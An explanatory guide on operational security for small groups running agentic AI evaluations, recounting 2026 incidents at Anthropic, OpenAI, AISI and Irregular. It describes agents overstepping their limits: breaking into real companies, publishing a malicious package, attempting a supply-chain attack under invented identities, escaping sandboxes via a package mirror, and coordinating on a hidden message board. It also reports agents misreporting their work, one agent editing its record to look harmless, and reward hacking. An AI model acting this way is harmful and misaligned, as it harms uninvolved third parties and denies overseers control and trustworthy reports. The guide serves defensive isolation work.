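# Minimum operational security for small organizations running evaluations of AI agents

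## What is an agentic evaluation, and what can go wrong in one?

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or an online account, and receives a score for what it did. In earlier tests, the model acted as a chatbot, and an evaluator judged its answers to questions. When a model uses tools, its score also depends on the environment where the task takes place and on the software that turns the model's text into actions, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The model and that software together make up the agent.

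Developers, government institutes and independent testers use agentic evaluations to find out whether a model can do tasks such as repairing a program or breaking into a network. The agent's commands run on a real computer, so a mistake can affect more than the test score. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that agents under test had reached real systems outside the test.

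### Four people and 500 runs

A small organization has no security team, nobody on duty at night or at weekends, and only rented infrastructure. These limits define "small" more than headcount does.

On the morning of Tuesday, 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had terminated every run within an hour, but the activity had started three days earlier, on Saturday. A group without such monitoring has little reason to expect that the victim will alert it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

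Suppose a four-person research group shares one cloud account and pays for a commercial model API, the online service through which a developer sells access to its model. The group wants to publish how well the model does on a public coding-and-shell benchmark with 100 tasks. Each task will get five attempts by an agent, or runs, for a total of 500. A typical task supplies a code repository with a failing test and asks the agent to fix it. The group plans to start the batch on Friday evening and read the results on Monday. None of this looks dangerous, and most of the runs will probably be uneventful.

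### One tool call, from request to score

The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, runs its actions, records them and scores the result. The group uses Inspect, AISI's open-source harness, and starts it on a machine rented through the cloud account.

For each run, Inspect first sets up a sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the agent's actions take place. The sandbox here is a container, which isolates its processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. Inspect copies the repository into the container and sends the task description, a list of tools and the group's API key to the model API. The model runs on the developer's servers and cannot execute anything on the group's machine. It returns text that includes a structured request to use the `bash` tool to run the repository's tests.

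Inspect now runs the code of the `bash` tool. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, outside the container, and only the work it passes to the sandbox, here the shell command, runs inside. Newcomers can easily get this wrong. If one of the four writes a custom tool that fetches web pages directly from its own code, the requests leave from the rented machine, with that machine's network access, whatever rules apply to the container.

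The command runs, the tests fail, and the container returns forty lines of error messages. Inspect adds them to the transcript, which records the run's prompts, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. (By default, it drops the beginning of any output above 10 MB, so the transcript can have gaps.) Inspect then sends the conversation back to the model API and receives the next request. This loop repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. Finally, the scorer, which is code in the harness, might run a set of hidden tests on the repaired repository and record a pass or fail. Some organizations use different terms. Anthropic, for example, calls a run a "trial" and a scorer a "grader".

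If everything works, the agent's influence ends at these points:

| Part | Where it runs | What the agent can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer's servers | Nothing on those servers |
| Harness | The rented machine, outside the container | Which tools run, and with what input |
| Sandbox | A container on the rented machine | Potentially every file and process in it |
| Transcript | A log that the harness writes | New entries, but no earlier ones |
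| Scorer | The harness, with some commands in the container | The work it submits for scoring |

METR, an independent evaluation organization, draws the same line in its platform, Hawk, and calls it the trust boundary. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the trusted process makes every call to the model, and the sandbox holds no model key. Hawk rejects any evaluation whose configuration contains a model key.

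Text still crosses the sandbox boundary at every step. The harness has to read output that the agent has shaped, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* raises the possibility that future agents will use that output to attack the harness. Some tools also run outside the sandbox. For example, several model developers offer web search that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat enabling it as granting network access.

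### What there is to lose

Computer-science teachers face an old version of this problem. Slides from a UT Austin course point out that grading homework means running a stranger's program with the grader's own privileges. The program could steal the grader's login keys, rewrite the tests so that they all pass, starve other jobs of computing power, or leave something running after grading ends. Most submissions are merely buggy, but the slides recommend designing for a hostile one.

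An agentic evaluation can put third parties at risk, as well as the organization's own machines and accounts. Third parties have the strongest claim to protection because they never agreed to take part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agents broke into both outside systems and OpenAI's internal ones. On the internal systems they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. The four-person group has far fewer secrets, but one cloud account gives access to all of them.

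Some evaluators also have confidential access to unreleased models or to versions with reduced safeguards. Anyone who obtained the key to such a model could use it for hacking without the usual filters. The group's key is an ordinary commercial one. If it leaked, the group would face a large bill and might have its account closed.

Then there are the benchmark's answers. Once they are public, later models can learn them or look them up, and the benchmark loses its value for everyone who uses it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset during the July incident, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records. (Hugging Face is a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets.)

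An evaluation can also produce a wrong score. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given reliability. According to OpenAI, the estimate for GPT-5.4 was first about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means earning credit through a shortcut the test designers did not intend. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An agent that escapes its sandbox to look up a solution inflates its score in the same way. A group that exists to produce such scores therefore has enough reason to care about isolation, even if no outsider is ever harmed.

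### Why the agent counts as an untrusted insider

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates harm that a user directs, harm from outside attackers, and harmful actions by the model that no one asked for. An evaluation has to guard mainly against the third kind, as in the case of the four-person group, which nobody is attacking. The risk remains with better models, which make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic has seen its Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key.

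Security engineers plan for insiders, people with legitimate access whose conduct the organization cannot vouch for. An agent with a shell fits this description even if it has no malice. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards concluding that their surroundings were simulated. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. But a team should not count on an agent to leave an honest record of what it did. In a case at AISI, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, and when someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

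The agents in these cases also rarely gave up. OpenAI's incident grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation in which the agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised during the incident.

An agent may try to break into other systems during an ordinary task as well as during a hacking test such as ExploitGym. Hacking tests may carry more of this risk because they reward breaking in, which a coding benchmark does not. Cyber evaluations also put unusual selection pressure on persistence and on working around obstacles, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But the earliest episode in OpenAI's technical report on the incident involved a spreadsheet. On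 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a sheet that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to force its way out through an internal software server. A coding benchmark with a missing file or a dead download link puts an agent in much the same position.

Developers run cyber classifiers, filters that block prohibited hacking, on the models they release. Evaluators often test models without these filters to measure what the models can do without them. The four-person group has the advantage of buying the commercial version, which has its filters on. Anthropic judged that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in the incidents it disclosed in July. Filters against hacking are less effective against an agent that finds a valid password in a configuration file and uses it to delete the wrong storage folder.

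The rate of incidents differed widely between two reviews. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, while Anthropic's first review found break-ins to real systems in 6 of 141,006. Over 500 runs, the AISI rate would give about 41 runs with out-of-scope actions, and the Anthropic rate about 0.02 runs with break-ins. Neither rate is a forecast for a coding benchmark, because the reviews counted different things and AISI's runs combined open internet access with a hard and sometimes misconfigured task. Still, the difference suggests that the set-up, which a small team controls, matters much more than the number of runs.

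### Tooling, host and network

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation controls which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the agent from escaping into or compromising the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which outside systems the agent can reach, including the internet.

A strong setting on one axis does not make up for a weak one on another. A sealed virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel) with an open internet connection protects only the host. The four-person group can't restrict the agent's tools much, because its benchmark is meant to test agents using a shell. Its containers provide modest host isolation, because they share a kernel with the rented machine. The group can strictly limit network access, provided the tasks come with their software already installed.

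When AISI released its toolkit, it was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, and it treated models that actively attack their sandbox as a subject for research. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were actively attacking their sandbox.

### Three kinds of failure

The scope of a run is the set of actions the agent is allowed to take and the targets and networks it is allowed to access. Anything the agent does beyond those limits is an out-of-scope action, whether or not a technical barrier failed. The out-of-scope actions in the 2026 incidents had different causes and require different remedies.

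Sometimes people leave a path open by mistake. In one case, Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which the agent must break into a test system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the environment, the models could reach the internet without bypassing any barrier. A connection test before the first run would have revealed this. The four-person group could make the same mistake by running a benchmark with the configuration it came with. Inspect's automatic container configuration switches the network off, but many benchmarks ship with a Compose file, which describes the containers they need and replaces Inspect's configuration. Unless that file also switches the network off, Docker, the software that runs the containers,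 allows outbound internet access by default.

In other cases the agent uses its legitimate access for something outside the scope of the evaluation. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. One agent used it to invent online identities and pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI states that the agent did not escape the sandbox. A connection test would have passed, because the network was configured as AISI intended. The remedies are narrower permissions, a scope written into the prompt, and monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

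In a sandbox escape, the agent breaks a technical barrier to reach what the sandbox was meant to wall off. OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet, but they could reach a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages so that the sandbox need not contact public registries. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the mirror. Protecting against such flaws takes a second barrier behind the first and an alarm that goes off if either fails, because neither a connection test nor a well-written scope would fix one.

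An incident can start as one kind and become another. Before OpenAI's agents broke anything, they left notes for each other on the package mirror, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. They were using permitted access beyond its scope, and the notes later helped other agents find the way out. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between its own operational failure and a failure of the model's alignment is not perfectly sharp. Open paths are the place to start for four people with a free afternoon before the batch begins, because they are easy to check for and an agent needs no special skill to use one.

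## How did agents reach real systems when internet access was open?

Most of the detailed public record of agents straying onto the open internet comes from two organizations' tests. Irregular, a contractor that builds security evaluations for AI developers, left a connection open by mistake, while AISI opened one on purpose.

### Seven runs in one contractor's environment

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth in September. Its first search had missed the fourth, so it then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to Anthropic, the four incidents involved seven runs and four Claude models, and each run included 10 to 34 hours of active work. All seven runs were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges that Irregular had built.

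The models were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and Anthropic also set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Each mistake made the other worse. A model that believes it has no internet access can assume that any real website it finds was built for the exercise. Without a list of permitted targets, nothing in the prompt contradicts that assumption.

### A fictional company with a real website

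Irregular designed one of the tests to see whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's production database. It made up a company name and checked for real companies and websites using it, but missed a little-known domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The instructions included the company's name and the internal addresses of its simulated systems, but did not rule out other targets.

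In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company's site. It downloaded the email addresses of all the site's users, deleted an account and copied chat histories, and stopped only when the site's backend no longer responded. Three other runs attacked the same company. Across the four runs, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the incidents it disclosed in July.

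In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described the site as a real website with real users, but it assumed the site was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. Blocking the connection would have kept the agent from reaching the site and removed one of its reasons for assuming the site was in scope. A better name check would also have helped, but only for a while, because people register new domains all the time. Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run.

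### A package that strangers installed

Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a different fictional company when it found a document with instructions for one of the company's simulated users to install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the simulated company to install it. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the designers intended this solution but is not sure.

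The model spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It reached the internet at about its thirtieth action and published the package at about its 1,400th. In between, it tried many email providers and searched for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Early on, it noted that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

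PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Such companies are about as well prepared for this kind of attack as any, but one of them still leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

The journalist Hakan (2026) reports in *The recent Anthropic security incident* that a member of an online group that traces AI agents' activity on the open web identified the package as `mlflow-ui` without waiting for Anthropic to publish its name. A small organization should assume that outsiders can find whatever its agents leave in public.

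The same control failed here as in the case of the shared company name. If the sandbox could have reached only an internal copy of the registry, the model could still have tried its plan, but no stranger would have installed the package.

### Two tasks that became impossible

In the other two incidents, the agent lost its target partway through.

An unreleased research model was working on a target machine that Irregular's environment shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the machine disappeared, the model searched for it and reached the public internet. It used roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) to reason about whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook some nearby machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one organization's systems. About 750 actions after losing its target, the model recognized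 the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

In July Anthropic saw this as encouraging because the newest of its three models had behaved best. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In the oldest case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which cut the target off. The model tried to quit because it could no longer complete the task, but the quit command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to quit seven more times. It also found the route to the internet that the research model would later use, and entered a third party's machine. There it found a password in a file, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private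 information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

Both agents began with the right machine and turned to other people's systems after it was gone, much as Opus 4.7 had turned to the real company after failing against the fictional one. Closing the network would have protected outsiders in all these cases. In the two runs that lost their targets, a check that the target was still running could also have ended either run early, and a working quit command would have let the Opus 4.6 version stop at its first request. The four-person group can add both with a few lines of code, and both save money by ending runs that can no longer produce a valid score.

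### One open connection, several disclosures

Models from other developers used the same environment. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) gives the same cause as Anthropic. The models exploited a basic weakness in the site, then found credentials and used them to operate it.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

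The four developers' failures were probably not all independent. Irregular states that all the public disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue that one customer disclosed on that day. This clearly covers OpenAI's Irregular case and probably Meta's. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* mentions the outlet's own summer report of three breaches at three labs involving one vendor, and Meta is the most likely third lab. Google's case is harder to place, because Irregular had published its account before the September report. AISI's incident did not involve Irregular.

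Irregular also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. That is consistent with the shared company name but not with the open connection, since Anthropic's incidents took place in several scenarios. At least five reported incidents, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, therefore stem from internet access that one contractor's environment should not have had. They are strong evidence of what a single network fault can do when many customers depend on the same environment, but much weaker evidence of how common such faults are among evaluators.

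Irregular's account explains why nobody noticed for months. A developer typically wants thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and the logs of a hacking test look suspicious even when nothing has gone wrong. At that rate, the four-person group's 500 runs would have less than a 5% chance of producing an incident. The group would learn almost nothing about whether its network was closed from 500 runs without an incident, so it has to test the connection directly.

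The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports criticism that Irregular disclosed less than AISI, which named the models, counted the incidents and said when they were detected. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such evaluations securely. Until contractors routinely publish the kind of detail AISI did, a small team that uses someone else's environment has to check it for itself.

### Internet access on purpose

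AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated multi-machine networks built for security exercises. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI later counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

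In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for keywords related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, according to programmer and blogger Willison's (2026) description of AISI's technical report. The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, corrupting software that a target is expected to install. It proposed a code change that contained malware, emailed the maintainers under invented names, and used a second account to vouch for the change. A human maintainer rejected it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment.

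The agents also affected one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also exposed a server in its own test environment to the internet, with attack code on it meant for the range. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. When agents can write to a public website, their runs can affect one another, which undermines the scores as well as the security. The 10 runs are therefore not 10 independent observations. According to AISI, most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

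Unlike the CTFs at Irregular, AISI's task had a written scope. The prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. It did not cover what they were allowed to do on the rest of the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

AISI also acknowledges that the task was hard and that mistakes made it harder. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. But agents with correct instructions sometimes went out of scope too, so the error cannot be the whole explanation.

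Willison was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions in place, and thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off. The criticism is fair. AISI's virtual machines protected its own systems, but not the people on GitHub. AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. An allowlist that let agents contact only approved download sites would have served the stated purpose of fetching tools. Because GitHub is itself a place to download tools, the rules would have needed to let agents read from a site without also letting them post there.

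AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, narrowly prevented it.

### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this reading, Anthropic gave the models a false premise and they did what it asked based on that premise, so the remedy is to fix the environment.

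By September, Anthropic had come to doubt that the models had believed the premise in good faith, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. In the most telling test, Anthropic showed other instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from that model's PyPI run, without its context. They read 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognize the evidence, but rarely did so when a task depended on ignoring it. Edits that made the surroundings look more real changed what the model wrote about them but had little effect on what it did.

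Opus 4.7 is a better example of the recklessness that Anthropic found alongside this biased reasoning, because it had identified the company as real. When asked afterwards whether it had authorization, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

Anthropic also found that its own training may have contributed. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second version, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

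AISI's researchers rebuilt the evaluation from their own incident as a simulation and came to a similar view of it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behavior, though less prominently.

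There are reasons to read these results cautiously. In a rebuilt evaluation, a model that concludes it is in a simulation is right, even if its reasons are bad. Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the transcripts, and it considers its readings of Mythos 5's internal state inconclusive. Mythos 5 also mostly stopped when it received an unambiguous message that a host was live on the public internet.

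Irregular argues that the shared-name incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behavior, because the real site was so poorly defended that most leading models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about capabilities, but it has little bearing on behavior, because how easy the site was to break into doesn't determine whether the model should have tried.

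The two readings partly agree. Even in September, Anthropic held that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI (2026) also partly blames alignment failures, but maintains that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The disagreement matters most to developers, who can change how they train a model. The four-person group cannot retrain a model, but the September reading means it cannot assume that a well-trained model will notice when a target is real and stop by itself.

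So far, nearly all the detailed analysis comes from organizations that were involved in the incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents.

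### The cases side by side

The first five rows all go back to the open connection in Irregular's environment.

| Who ran the test | Instructions to the agent | What the agent could reach | What the agent did | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Find a user's name at a fictional company; no internet access; no limits on where to look | The open internet, including a real company with a nearly identical name | Took credentials and user data; deleted an account | Blocked egress; a fresh name check; a written scope |
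| Anthropic, with Mythos 5 | Hack a fictional company; no internet access; no limits on where to look | The open internet, including PyPI | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems; entered a security company's database | Blocked egress with an internal package mirror; a written scope |
| Anthropic, with an internal research model | Attack machines behind a gateway; no internet access; no limits on where to look | The open internet, through the target machines | Scanned about 9,000 targets; broke into one organization; then stopped | Blocked egress from the targets too; a check that the target was still running |
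| Anthropic, with an early Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Capture a flag; no internet access; no limits on where to look | The open internet, by the same route as the research model | Tried to quit; then took over a third party's machine and read personal information | Blocked egress; a working quit command |
| Irregular, with OpenAI models | Find hidden information in a simulated environment; no internet access | The open internet, including a real site with the fictional target's name | Exploited the site and used credentials found there | Blocked egress; a fresh name check |
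| AISI, with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (10 of 122 runs) | Attack the named range networks; some systems out of scope; no rules for using the internet | The open internet, by design | Attempted a supply-chain attack under false identities; misused outside accounts and services | An allowlist; rules for internet use; monitoring able to stop a run |

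## How did agents get out of an environment that had no direct internet access?

In Irregular's and AISI's environments, the agents used an internet connection that was already open. OpenAI's sandboxes had no such connection, and the agents got out through the internal package mirror. In its first statement, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) described a highly isolated environment where agents could use the network only to install packages through this mirror.

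### One mirror for many runs

OpenAI gave each run its own container, but many training and evaluation workloads shared a package mirror, and many of them logged in with the same credential. The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory, which fetches packages from public registries and caches them.

Such a mirror needs an internet connection, and the sandbox needs a connection to the mirror. The mirror's software is the only barrier between the agent and the internet, and its developers designed it to deliver packages, not to contain an attacker.

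### Notes left in May

The first agents to misuse the mirror were in training, not taking a hacking test. In training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April. On 8 May, the agent with the spreadsheet task also left a file there during its failed attempt to get out. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the mirror asking for it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes, and over time they added their own.

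The agents could communicate across runs using only their download credential, because the mirror stored what they wrote. OpenAI meant the runs to be separate, and their containers were separate, but any storage that one run can write to and another can read is a communication channel. According to OpenAI, these channels often began when an agent saved a note for its own later use and another agent came across it.

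By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them use the mirror to send requests to outside addresses. They relied partly on information from the notes. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant either was.

Other agents got out by a different route on the same day. Some tasks had controlled access to websites through a second shared service, a web cache. Agents used the cache, along with login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, to set up a small relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July breach.

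### From a shared credential to administrator access

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that could read the messages earlier models had left on the mirror. This was apparently the internal research model that later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

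On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw that let them exchange the shared download credential for an administrator's. Within about 20 minutes they had created two administrator accounts, and three days later they were running their own programs on the mirror.

Separate credentials would have made it easier to see which run was misusing the mirror and to cut off only that run. They would not have closed the flaw, because each agent would still have had a credential to exchange.

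On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the mirror and it stopped working. Responders found the unauthorized changes, took the mirror offline and replaced it with a fresh installation on 6 July. The rebuild erased the messages. Responders also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Almost all public information about what happened in May and June comes from OpenAI. The outside reviewers who later examined the incident saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

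### Less than two days after the rebuild

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new mirror went into service. OpenAI had closed one way of abusing the mirror, but it had other flaws and was still connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

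The message board returned the same day. An agent stuck on its task discovered that it could create folders in the mirror's cache without logging in. Seven hours later, it used a folder name to ask for help. Removing the shared credential had not prevented this because the mirror also accepted anonymous requests.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, note in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents could post with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As they understand it, Artifactory is not designed to stop its users from seeing one another's activity. OpenAI's first statement emphasized previously unknown flaws, which explain how the agents reached the internet. But the agents could communicate with each other through the mirror's normal functions, so a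 fully patched mirror might still have let them do so.

The rebuild also could not undo what the new model had learned. OpenAI acknowledges that the model trained while the first message board and the route to the internet existed, and that its training reinforced the use of improvised channels. A small team that only tests models won't cause this problem, but it usually can't know what habits a model learned in training.

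On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through the mirror, which the controls had to allow it to reach.

### What the message board changed

According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Those that did usually had a task that was impossible to solve as intended.

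Normally, a run ends when its budget runs out, and the agent's findings are lost. The board allowed the work to continue. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Agents with the same task formed teams, and some with little budget left gave up their own attempts to gather information for the rest. A score from such a run doesn't measure what one agent can do alone.

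The board also affected what the agents were willing to do. In an example from OpenAI, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Some agents refused to join, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents established on the board before the attack took part, some perhaps only briefly. They found no agent that tried to alert a human.

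These findings have limits. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. About 7% of those transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, though the reviewers saw only small tests of this. They believe the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, but are unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

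### From the mirror to Hugging Face

On 9 July, agents found an easier way to use the internet than the mirror. Someone had rented a sandbox from Modal, a cloud provider, to run a hacking benchmark called CyberGym. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that this customer had published an access point where anyone on the internet could run code without logging in. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports Hugging Face's later correction that the operator was an unknown third party and that the standard CyberGym software has no such access point.

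A small organization could easily be in that operator's position. Even if it never tests a dangerous model, someone else's agents could use its machine to attack a third party.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. Processing these datasets caused Hugging Face's servers first to expose their own secrets and later to run the agents' commands. Less than 13 hours after first running commands in one server process, the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together to run containers.

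Hugging Face had made some of the same design choices as OpenAI. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* mentions one shared credential with full administrator rights over a cluster.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered many of these actions from logs on the Modal sandbox. It found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the two benchmarks. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and messaging platform.

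Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not yet identify the model behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July.

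The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face inferred that they had come to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI agreed in its first statement. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The reviewers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap.

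Still, the agents had a reason to care about the scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks before attacking Hugging Face. If the reviewers are right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

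### Administrator access to a research cluster

Meanwhile, the agents had continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they exploited another flaw in the mirror and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. They left the key, along with code for using it, in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the key and code during a separate evaluation. The key still worked, and they used it to regain administrator access.

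On the same day, agents broke out of the container that held the mirror and took control of the host machine. Someone had already published an exploit for a flaw in the machine's Linux kernel, so the agents did not need to discover anything new for this step. A patched kernel would have stopped this attack.

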